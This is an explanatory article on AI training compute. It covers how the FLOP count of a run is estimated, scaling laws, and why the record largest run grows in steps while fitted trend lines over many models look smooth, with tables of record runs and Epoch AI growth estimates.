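# The largest AI training run and the compute trend line: why one grows in steps while the other looks smooth

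## Training compute and two ways to describe its growth

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It has grown several-fold a year since about 2010, and analysts use it to compare models and project the size of future ones. They commonly describe its growth either by tracking the largest known training run or by fitting a straight line through many models and reporting the slope as a yearly rate. Both methods use the same estimates, but for about two years their results seemed inconsistent.

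### What a training run is

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on real numbers. (The similar abbreviation FLOP/s means operations per second and describes the speed of a chip.) A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the usual way of counting. Passing one token through the model costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about four more. So

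C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 with 175 billion parameters after training it on 300 billion tokens, this comes to about 3×10^23 FLOP. A machine doing a thousand trillion operations a second would need roughly ten years for that.

A training run is the computation that produces one finished model. It excludes earlier experiments, failed attempts and the later work of answering users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of AI companies' spending on compute to research and development. A company can therefore add many chips without its largest run growing.

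Most runs have two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a large body of data, which for a language model mostly means guessing the next token. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then makes the model more useful, often through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4, the company's leading model of 2023, about the same average score on multiple-choice exams before and after post-training. But Bengio and colleagues find that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used.

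### Growth factors and logarithmic scales

On an ordinary chart of training compute, the newest models would be so far above the older ones that the older ones would all appear to lie along the bottom. Analysts therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by a fixed number, usually ten. The distance from 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP is the same as the distance from 10^25 to 10^26, although the second gap contains a hundred times as many operations. Growth by a constant factor each year appears as a straight line. A factor of two takes up less than a third of a tenfold step, so a run can have double the compute that a trend line predicts and still look close to it.

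The slope of such a line is a growth factor per year, meaning the number of times larger the quantity becomes in twelve months. For a growth factor g, the doubling time in months is

12 × log 2 / log g.

Compute that grows 4x a year doubles every 6 months, and compute that grows 5x a year doubles about every 5.2 months. This small difference in doubling time compounds. Over five years, growth of 4x a year multiplies compute by about 1,000, while 5x a year multiplies it by about 3,000.

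### Why analysts track compute

Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, matters because it predicts fairly well how good the model will be at its pretraining task.

Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how well a model does that task. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over text the model has not seen. A lower loss is better. In natural logarithms, a loss of 3 means the model gave the right token a probability of about 5 percent, and a loss of 2 means about 14 percent. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss does not reflect post-training at all, though it can forecast how strong a model will be when pretraining ends. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and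 Intelligence* that most other techniques in modern AI only make use of what a model has already gained from learning to predict.

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to its size, the amount of training data or the amount of compute. Kaplan and colleagues trained many small language models and found that, when developers divide compute well between model size and data, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.050. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the loss by about 0.89. A loss that starts at 3.00 falls to 2.67 with ten times the compute, 2.38 with a hundred times and 2.12 with a thousand times. The successive drops are 0.33, 0.29 and 0.26, so each tenfold increase requires ten times as much additional compute as the last and reduces the loss by less. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

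This simple form cannot hold for ever, because text is partly unpredictable and no model can guess all of it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added a floor:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here E is the loss of an ideal predictor. The second term is the penalty for having a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for training it on a limited amount of data. More compute can shrink those two penalties but not E. In terms of compute alone, the formula becomes L = E + A/C^α, with different constants.

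OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of the company's own code by fitting a curve with a floor to the losses of small models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after the main run began, without looking at the run's partial results. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) refits the same curve and gives an exponent of 0.120 for the part of the loss above the floor. With that exponent, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a quarter of the remaining loss above the floor.

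How developers use the compute matters too. Kaplan and colleagues had advised that developers with ten times the compute should train a model with 5.5 times the parameters on only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They attributed part of the disagreement to the earlier experiments, which had used the same training schedule for every model and so made shorter training look less effective than it could be. To test their advice, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tasks. The same number of FLOP can therefore produce quite different models, and analysts use a separate quantity, effective compute, to account for such gains in efficiency.

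A scaling law is a pattern in past experiments, and it may fail outside their range. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula, when fitted to smaller runs, predicted the loss of larger ones less accurately as the gap in compute widened. Loss is also only an indirect measure of what people want from a model, and individual skills are harder to predict than average loss. OpenAI could predict GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. But on another task, where performance had been getting worse with scale, GPT-4 reversed the trend.

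Even so, Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that maintains a large public database of AI models, regards compute as the best available predictor of broad capabilities. It credits increases in scale with about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade ending in 2024. That share is an average and could be very different in any particular two-year period.

Compute also has the practical advantage that outsiders can often estimate it. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, hardware or training compute, so every published figure for that run is an outside estimate. Developers have been at least as secretive about loss. OpenAI published its loss record only in November 2026, and Anthropic followed in December, so for most of the period in question compute was the best measure available to outsiders. Using the OpenAI data, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting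 a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

### The record run and the fitted trend

The record run is the training run with the highest known or estimated compute up to a given date. Its compute is a running maximum, so it jumps when a new run exceeds the old record and otherwise stays level. It falls only if someone revises an estimate. A flat stretch is a period in which no known run clearly exceeds the record. Because one model sets the value, a single bad estimate or undisclosed run can distort it for as long as the model in question would hold the record.

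The fitted trend uses many models. An analyst takes the date and the compute of each, converts compute to logarithms and finds the straight line that lies closest to the points:

log₁₀ C = a + b × t,

where t is the date in years. The growth factor per year is 10^b, so a slope of 0.60 means 4x a year and a slope of 0.70 means 5x. The choice of models matters. Epoch AI has fitted lines to "notable" models, which are highly cited, state of the art, historically important or widely used, and to "frontier" models, which were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. In a large sample one new release barely moves the line. And since the analyst has chosen to fit a straight line, it will look smooth however unevenly the models arrive.

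People often quote the two descriptions together. A current summary by Epoch AI gives a yearly growth rate for frontier language models and, in the next sentence, names xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run. A reader could easily assume that the compute of the largest run grows at that rate.

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that training compute had recently grown 4–5x a year and that GPT-4 used 2×10^25 FLOP. Two years of growth at that rate would have produced a run 16 to 25 times as large as GPT-4's. Instead, the largest known run stayed within a small multiple of GPT-4's from 2022 into 2024, and only then made a large jump. Either one of these descriptions was mistaken, or the trend line can rise steeply while the largest run barely grows.

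The record run suits questions about extremes, such as whether anyone has trained a model with a given amount of compute, or how far developers have gone beyond the range in which they have tested scaling laws. The fitted trend is usually better for questions about pace. It can show how quickly a group of developers has been scaling up, and it gives a baseline for how much compute a leading model might use in a few years. Neither shows which model is the most capable. Gopher and Chinchilla used the same compute but differed in capability, and post-training can widen such differences.

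The sections below start with the list of runs, since both measures depend on it, and then cover fitting the line and checking it against the record. That comparison identifies a flat stretch, which is discussed next, along with what developers improved in the meantime. The remaining sections consider whether the newly published loss data offer a way around compute altogether, and then how to read the two measures.

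## Building the record of the largest run

The list of record runs has about ten entries since 2017. Most of the recent figures are outside estimates, because leading developers rarely publish how much compute they used. An analyst has to estimate the compute of each candidate run, decide which operations to count and which date to use, and then remove every run that was no larger than an earlier one.

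### Estimating one run

The easiest case is a developer that publishes its model's size and the amount of training data. Meta did this for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024 for anyone to download. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405×10^9) × (15.6×10^12) ≈ 3.8×10^25 FLOP.

Meta's paper gives the same number. Epoch AI prefers this method whenever it has enough information to use it, according to *Estimation*, its guide to filling gaps in its database. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, N must be the number of parameters used per token. Unofficial descriptions of GPT-4 give it about 1.8 trillion parameters, of which about 280 billion are used per token, so counting all of them would overstate its compute more than sixfold.

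If the size or the data is secret, the hardware may offer another way in:

C ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × training time.

Peak speed is the manufacturer's rating for the chip. Utilisation is the percentage of that speed used for useful training work, and it is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI puts the typical range for large runs at 30–50%.

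Analysts have to estimate GPT-4 this way, from secondhand reports. *GPT-4 Tokens*, a repost of an unofficial description of the model, has OpenAI using about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days at 32–36% utilisation. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. With the middle of each range, and 86,400 seconds in a day,

25,000 × (3.12×10^14) × 0.34 × 95 × 86,400 ≈ 2.2×10^25 FLOP.

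Epoch AI, also working from hardware and training time, settled on 2.1×10^25. The low end of every range would give 1.9×10^25 and the high end 2.4×10^25. This narrow spread leaves out the main doubt, which is whether the unofficial description is right. *Compute-intensive models*, a table from Epoch AI's database with notes on each estimate, gives a 90% confidence interval of 8.2×10^24 to 4.4×10^25, so the top is more than five times the bottom.

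Counting operations also gives about 2.2×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, using 280 billion parameters in use and the usual secondhand figure of 13 trillion tokens. This is not an independent check, because these numbers trace back to the same unofficial description as the chip count. If that description is wrong, both estimates could be wrong.

Companies' comparisons between runs also help in estimating compute. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said that Grok 2 used more compute than GPT-4 and that Grok 3 used about 15 times as much as Grok 2. If these statements are accurate, Grok 3 used more than 15 × 2.1×10^25, or about 3.2×10^26 FLOP, although any error in the GPT-4 figure would change this bound by the same proportion. Epoch AI used these statements and the training time of a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips to estimate 4.6×10^26 FLOP. A later Epoch AI list of training clusters gives 80,000 chips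 and 3.5×10^26 FLOP for Grok 3.

### Working backwards from test scores

For some models there is too little information for any of this, so analysts have to infer compute from performance. Epoch AI starts with models whose training compute it knows and collects their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute. It then uses each curve to estimate how much compute a model whose compute is unknown would have needed to get its score, and takes the median of the estimates across all benchmarks.

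To test this method, Epoch AI hid the compute of known models one at a time and estimated it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the method gave 2.6×10^25 FLOP, about a third too low. For DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, it gave 4.6×10^24 FLOP, when the actual figure was 1.0×10^24.

Unusually efficient models can be expected to produce errors like the one for DeepSeek-V2. Developers keep learning how to get more out of the same compute, and a model that benefits from this appears to have used more compute than it did. Epoch AI tries to limit the problem by fitting its curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It did not apply the method to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other models and whose estimate would probably have been too high. It also leaves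 out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which score better partly because they do more computation while answering.

Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google DeepMind announced in December 2023, matters most for the record, but its training compute is one of the hardest to estimate. Google named the type of chip it used but did not say exactly how many. Epoch AI estimated 5×10^25 FLOP from the model's benchmark scores and what its notes call "guesstimates" about the hardware, including a figure of 57,000 chips.

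Epoch AI attaches a confidence label to each entry in its database. "Confident" means a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of 3 of the estimate. The factor is 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". A separate Epoch AI list of models above 10^25 FLOP uses the labels "high-precision", "low-precision" and "speculative". GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra are both low-precision on that list and speculative in the database.

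These labels are imprecise. Taken literally, "speculative" would put GPT-4's training compute anywhere from 7×10^23 to 6.5×10^26 FLOP, although Epoch AI's own interval for that model is far narrower. The list and the database also disagree for some models. Doubao-pro, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, is labeled high-precision on the list but speculative in the database. The database notes show that its token count depends on a guess about how much of a 500-terabyte collection ByteDance used. For any model that might hold the record, the notes are worth reading as well as the label.

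### What to count

The next problem is deciding where a run begins and ends, and in particular whether to count the reinforcement learning that usually follows pretraining. The field guide to Epoch AI's database defines training compute as pretraining plus fine-tuning, while *Estimation* puts fine-tuning compute in a separate column. The difference was minor while post-training added little to the total. It could matter a good deal for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and described as having had reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 is 5.0×10^26 FLOP, only 1.1 to 1.4 times its two figures for Grok 3, so Grok 4 might not be a record if only pretraining were counted.

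Synthetic data, meaning machine-generated training data, raises a similar difficulty. In 2017 DeepMind trained AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero to play the board game Go. According to Epoch AI, most of their training compute went into simulating games to generate data, and the usual totals include that compute. The convention for language models is to leave it out. A developer may have one model write text for another to learn from, but the formula 6 × N × D counts only the compute used to train the second model.

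Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. If a model of the same size generated all the training text, counting that compute would add roughly a third to the total. It would add more if the generating model were larger or if the developer discarded most of its output.

Some systems consist of several models that train side by side. A 2021 post on the forum LessWrong, *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, estimated 2.0×10^23 FLOP for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. That total covers 12 agents, each training for 44 days. It would put AlphaStar's compute level with AlphaGo Zero's, but a single agent's share is 1.7×10^22 FLOP, less than a tenth of the record at the time.

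The number format also affects the FLOP count. Chips such as the H100 can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Epoch AI does not adjust for this, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit can nearly double its FLOP count with the same chips in the same time. The extra operations let the model process more tokens, but each operation is less precise. When a developer does not name its format, an analyst estimating compute from hardware has to guess. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model trained for a week on one chip. Its developers did not report the precision they used or whether they used the chip's specialised circuits, and that alone leaves a fourfold uncertainty.

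### Which date to use

Epoch AI dates a model by its publication, announcement or release. This is practical because developers seldom reveal when training ended, but the recorded date can be months later than the end of training. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023.

The choice between training and release dates affects the length of the flat stretch. GPT-4's release and Grok 3's, in February 2025, are 23 months apart. Counting from the end of GPT-4's training in August 2022 gives 30 months, but this compares the end of one run with the release of another. If xAI needed two months to turn the finished Grok 3 run into a product, the two runs ended 28 months apart. The interval between GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra changes proportionally more, from 9 months between releases to 16 months between the end of GPT-4's training and Gemini Ultra's announcement.

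The table below uses release dates because they are available for every model. They are better for describing which models the public could use, though the date training ended is better for describing how fast developers were scaling up.

It also leaves out unfinished runs. In April 2025 Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth, a model still in training, which Epoch AI provisionally estimated at 5.2×10^25 FLOP. Grok 3 had already passed that level, so including Behemoth would not have changed the record.

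### The record runs since 2017

Most of the compute figures in the table come from Epoch AI. The figures for AlphaGo and GPT-6 Astra need more explanation, which follows the table. The table also includes three runs that did not set records, for comparison.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of previous record | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Master | DeepMind | January 2017 | above 10^23 | more than 10 | Outside estimate, mostly simulated games |
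| AlphaGo Zero | DeepMind | October 2017 | about 2×10^23 | up to 2 | Outside estimate, mostly simulated games |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1×10^23 | about 1.5 | Published size and data |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 8.6×10^23 | 2.8 | Published size and data |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5×10^24 | 2.9 | Published size and data |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | 8.4 | Secondhand hardware reports; low precision |
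| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0×10^25 | 2.4 | Test scores and guessed hardware; low precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8×10^25 | not a record | Published size and data; high precision |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 17 February 2025 | 3.5×10^26 (earlier estimate 4.6×10^26) | 7 (earlier estimate 9) | Cluster and company statements; high precision |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 27 February 2025 | 6.4×10^25 | not a record | Outside estimate; low precision |
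| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0×10^26 | 1.4 | Outside estimate; 200,000 chips |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | less than GPT-4.5 | not a record | Outside estimate |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | just under 10^27 | nearly 2 | Outside estimate; no stated margin |

An earlier flat stretch followed AlphaGo and lasted at least as long as the one after GPT-4. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) describes the two AlphaGo programs as the first models above 10^23 FLOP, with more than ten times the compute of anything before them. It reports no other run on a similar scale until Meena, a Google chatbot, in 2020. The LessWrong post puts Meena at 1.8×10^23 FLOP, slightly below AlphaGo Zero.

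GPT-3 followed in May 2020, 31 months after AlphaGo Zero, with perhaps one and a half times its compute. That margin is small enough for an error in the AlphaGo estimate to wipe it out. One early data set did in fact have AlphaGo Zero above GPT-3, and on those figures AlphaGo Zero held the record for almost four years, until August 2021. (The AlphaGo runs also distort fitted trends, and Epoch AI leaves them out of some of its own.)

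From late 2021 into 2022 the record is much more certain because Microsoft, Nvidia and Google published the size of their models and the amount of training data. Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale*, the Italian version of a New York Times article, gives GPT-3.5 about 2.6×10^24 FLOP, which is 4% more than PaLM. That difference is too small to show which run was larger when one of the figures is an outside estimate, so GPT-3.5 has no row in the table. GPT-4 then raised the record more than eightfold, the biggest step since AlphaGo Master, just before the flat stretch began.

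GPT-4.5 came out ten days after Grok 3. Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute is higher than the one for Gemini Ultra, so GPT-4.5 would briefly have held the record if OpenAI had released it two weeks earlier. The estimate is weak, but the true figure would have to be more than five times the estimate for GPT-4.5 to have beaten Grok 3.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* concludes that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, having focused on post-training. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that earlier GPT generations had each been about a hundred times larger than the one before, and that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue that pattern.

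OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, came close to that number. Bhatia gives its training compute as nearly 10^27 FLOP and more than fifty million times GPT-1's 1.8×10^19, which together imply a total between 9×10^26 and 10^27. Bhatia describes the article's figures as estimates. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributes them to Epoch AI, and the article's figure for GPT-4 does match Epoch AI's.

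OpenAI's disclosures about its hardware are consistent with the estimate that Astra's training took 9.5×10^26 operations. The company called Astra its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). (A GPU is the type of chip most developers use for training.) PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* identifies them as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation. Nvidia rates each GPU at about 2.5×10^15 16-bit operations per second. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them would need about 110 days to perform that many operations, or 55 days in 8-bit arithmetic. Either would be a normal length for a large run. This makes the estimate plausible but doesn't confirm it, because a run twice as long, using twice the compute, would also be plausible.

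### Did the record really stay near 2×10^25?

On Epoch AI's figures, the record stayed at GPT-4's 2.1×10^25 FLOP until December 2023, when Gemini Ultra raised it to about 2.4 times that level. It then stayed at the new level for 14 months. The claim that the record stayed near GPT-4's level from 2022 into 2024 is therefore only partly right.

Gemini Ultra was probably a record, but it would not be surprising if it was not. Its central estimate is just above the top of the 90% interval for GPT-4, but has a wide margin of error. If the Gemini estimate has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3, there is about an 85% chance that Gemini Ultra used more compute than GPT-4. If the estimate is accurate only to within a factor of 31, as its label in the database implies, the chance falls to about 66%. Both figures assume that the errors in the two estimates are independent and symmetrical on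 a logarithmic scale.

The figure may also be too high because the record is the maximum of several uncertain estimates, and the highest estimate tends to be one that erred upwards. Epoch AI gives lower figures for the other large runs before Grok 3, with 3.8×10^25 for GPT-4o, 3.6×10^25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.0×10^25 for Grok 2. The first two come from benchmark scores, so they carry the errors of that method.

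Llama 3.1 405B is better evidence that the record had risen, because its compute is not in serious doubt and is 1.8 times the central estimate for GPT-4. Even without Gemini Ultra, then, the record had probably risen by July 2024. The remaining uncertainty is about GPT-4, whose interval extends a little above Llama's figure.

So the record most likely about doubled between the release of GPT-4 and the end of 2024. If the Gemini estimate is right, it grew by a factor of 2.4, equivalent to about 1.6x a year over the 23 months before Grok 3. An increase of that size is hard to distinguish from estimation error here, so the period was flat only in the sense that no known run clearly exceeded GPT-4's.

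The size of the next jump also depends on whether Gemini Ultra is counted. Grok 3 used about 17 times as much compute as GPT-4, but only 7 times as much as Gemini Ultra, or 9 times on Epoch AI's earlier estimate. The jump was therefore "more than tenfold" only if measured from GPT-4 rather than from Gemini Ultra, the record that Grok 3 replaced.

In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues calculated that the top models would pass 10^26 FLOP during 2024 if training compute kept growing 4x a year. Grok 3, the first model known to pass it, came out about seven weeks after the end of 2024.

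### Runs that nobody has disclosed

A record of known runs can miss the largest one. Epoch AI has a training compute figure for only 1,429 of the 3,731 models in its database, or 38%. Most of the models without a figure are small and don't affect the record. But 8 of the 33 models on its list of those above 10^25 FLOP also lack a numerical estimate, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. Epoch AI could not confidently rule out that another 22 models exceed that threshold.

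Rahman and colleagues look for candidates on benchmark leaderboards, reasoning that the models with the most compute tend to score best. They also check download sites and announcements from the major developers. They searched for news in 15 languages other than English, and the Chinese searches turned up many models they had not known about. These methods miss any model that its developer has not disclosed, and the researchers do not know how many such models exist.

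OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but didn't announce it until March 2023. In between, a public record of the largest run would have listed PaLM, even though GPT-4 had used more than eight times as much compute.

Hiding a run of that size has since become easier. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could do about 70 GPT-4-scale runs in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took. Together, those runs would use about 1.5×10^27 FLOP, three times the estimate for Grok 4. The capacity for a run well beyond the known record therefore existed by December 2025, although a company may well have preferred to divide that capacity among experiments, smaller models and serving users.

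Developers sometimes give partial information. In a March 2025 blog entry, Willison (2025) relayed a message from Anthropic saying that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI used the cost to estimate the model's training compute at between 1.1×10^25 and 1.0×10^26 FLOP. Such a statement is enough to exclude a model from the record, but Anthropic also said that its future models would be much bigger.

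Public evidence for those later models is thin. A discussion on LessWrong, *My picture of the present in AI*, suggests about 10^27 FLOP for Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful line of models. The estimate starts from a guess that one run might have occupied 300 megawatts of Anthropic's chips. These could perform about 4×10^20 8-bit operations per second, which comes to 1.3×10^27 over three months at 40% utilisation. In 16-bit arithmetic, the same chips would manage about half as much. Another LessWrong post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives the same 1.3×10^27 figure for "probably Mythos 5". Mythos may therefore have used more compute than Astra or considerably less, and these calculations are too loose to justify a row in the table. The table also omits Claude Fable and Google's Gemini 4. As Bhatia notes, the large AI companies do not give details of how they train their systems.

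Even careful sources can therefore name different record holders. Epoch AI's September 2026 summary lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, but in October the New York Times published a figure nearly twice as high for Astra. The summary may not yet have included Astra, which OpenAI also released in September.

The known record may be too low because larger runs are missing from it, or too high because a run's compute was overestimated, so it is not strictly a lower bound on the true record, as people often call it. Epoch AI has already revised its estimate for Grok 3 down by about a quarter. As of December 2026, someone has almost certainly completed a run of several times 10^26 FLOP, and the largest run so far is probably around 10^27 FLOP or above.

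## Fitting the trend line

Analysts must choose which models to include before they fit a trend line, and this choice can change the estimated growth rate more than any later step. Published estimates for various periods since 2010 range from about 2x to 11x a year, although most come from versions of the same database.

### From a list of models to a growth rate

Each model is a point with a release date t and a logarithm of compute, y = log₁₀ C. The method of least squares picks the straight line that makes the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points as small as possible. Its slope is

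b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²,

where t̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the models. The growth factor per year is 10^b.

For example, the five record runs from GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra have an average date of late April 2022 and an average base-10 logarithm of compute of 24.57. The numerator sums to 4.89 and the denominator to 7.31, so the slope b is 0.67, which means compute grows 4.7x a year.

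Five models are too few for a reliable estimate, though. The formula weights each model by how far its date is from the average, so the models at either end have most of the influence. Removing PaLM, which came out close to the average date, barely changes the rate, while removing GPT-3 raises it to 6.9x.

Analysts measure this kind of sensitivity with a bootstrap. From a list of n models they draw n at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so some models appear several times and others not at all. They fit a line to the new list and repeat the process, often 1,000 times. The middle 90% of the resulting slopes is the 90% interval. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) also multiplied each compute figure by a random number between ½ and 2 to allow for errors in the estimates. Researchers first built what is now Epoch AI's database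 for that study.

A bootstrap interval reflects only the uncertainty from which models happen to be on the list. It does not account for a badly chosen population, undisclosed runs, or errors that all go in the same direction. If analysts tended to overestimate the compute used for recent models with few disclosed details, the line would be too steep, and the interval could still be narrow.

The last step is to check whether one straight line is enough. The usual alternative has a kink at some date t*:

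log₁₀ C = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − t*).

The slope is b before the kink and b + c after it. An analyst can also let the line jump up or down at t*. Extra flexibility never makes the fit to existing points worse, so the comparison needs a penalty for it. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which for a least-squares fit is roughly

n × ln(RSS / n) + k × ln n,

where RSS is the sum of squared distances from the line and k is the number of quantities the analyst had to estimate. Lower scores are better.

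### Epoch AI's 2024 estimates

The figure of 4–5x a year comes from a study that Epoch AI published in May 2024. By then, Epoch's database had compute estimates for 333 notable models released since 2010, compared with 98 in the 2022 study.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Frontier models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
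| Frontier models, recent | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
| Top ten language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |
| All notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x |

Epoch AI describes the interval for the top language models as 90% in its text but 80% in its summary. The "4–5x" range is Epoch AI's judgement of what the various results have in common rather than the output of any single fit, and it leaves out the fastest result.

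Notable models range from small research projects to the largest commercial systems, because a model can qualify through citations or historical importance alone. The line through them therefore describes growth across a wide range of work. Frontier models had to be in the top ten by compute when they were released, so their line describes growth among the largest models. Their compute grew faster over the whole period, so the gap between the largest models and the rest widened.

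The 9.5x figure partly reflects language models catching up with other systems, which can happen only once. In 2017 language models were small compared with the largest systems for other tasks, such as playing Go. They then grew very quickly until about mid-2020, when GPT-3 came out and the largest language models became the largest models of any kind. Epoch AI found that a line with a kink in June 2020 fit the top ten language models much better than a single line, with growth of 5.0x a year after the kink. A version that also allowed a jump fit about equally well and gave 6.7x, so the evidence does not rule out a rate somewhat above 5x.

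Epoch AI also fitted lines to the top models of individual companies and found growth of 5.3x a year for OpenAI, 4.9x for Google DeepMind and 7.1x for Meta. The intervals overlap, so the figures do not show that Meta was scaling up faster than the others.

A trend line fitted only to models above a fixed compute threshold would be too flat. Epoch AI, for example, has a separate category of "large-scale" models, those above 10^23 FLOP. In 2020 a model had to be close to the record to qualify, but by 2024 it could be hundreds of times smaller than the record. The category therefore includes models from the early years that were exceptional for their time and many ordinary ones from later years.

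Epoch AI tested whether the choice of ten models mattered by repeating the frontier fit with every group from the top 5 to the top 20. The growth rate stayed between 5.15x and 5.44x a year. This suggests the choice mattered little, but the groups overlap heavily, since every top-5 model is also a top-20 model. The published results stop at the top 5, so they do not cover the top model alone, which would be the record run.

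Another change to the definition had a much bigger effect. In 2022 the researchers picked out large models by how far they stood above others of about the same date, using a cutoff they chose to match their visual impression of the chart. Applied to the 2024 data, that definition gives growth of 3.7x a year, compared with 5.3x for the running top ten over the same period. Both definitions are reasonable ways to identify the leading models. Epoch AI prefers the top ten because it is simpler and less sensitive to outliers, but the gap between the two results is at least twice as wide as either one's 90% interval.

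### Did growth slow down around 2018?

A single trend line from 2010 to 2024 may cover two periods with different growth rates. When Epoch AI allowed a kink in the frontier trend, the BIC score improved by 21 points, and the kinked line fit better than the straight one in every bootstrap sample. The best-fitting date for the kink was January 2018, although any date from October 2016 to August 2019 was plausible. After the kink, frontier training compute grew 4.2x a year.

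These figures leave out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Including them lowers the estimate of recent growth to 3.3x a year, with an interval of 2.8x to 4.1x. The two programs used far more training compute than earlier models and came out just before the kink, so they pull the first part of the line upwards. Because the two parts have to meet, the second part starts higher and must be flatter to fit the later models.

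In Epoch AI's tables, when the AlphaGo programs were included but the line could jump at the break, recent growth was 4.4x a year, and the BIC score was better than when the line changed slope without jumping. The low figure of 3.3x therefore depends both on including the programs and on requiring the two parts of the line to meet.

Lohn's earlier paper, *Scaling AI* (2023), also pointed to a slowdown. It used models with at least a tenth of the compute of the previous record holder. A kinked line again fitted better, this time by 32 BIC points, and Lohn counts a difference of 5 to 10 as strong evidence. Lohn thought rising costs and diminishing returns were probably responsible, and that nobody was likely to train a model large enough to continue the trend of the 2010s.

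That prediction has held up so far. Frontier compute grew 6.9x a year from 2010 to June 2020. At that rate, the record would have grown from GPT-3's level to about 6×10^28 FLOP by September 2026, about sixty times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. But growth did not keep slowing, and later estimates for the leading language models are close to 5x a year.

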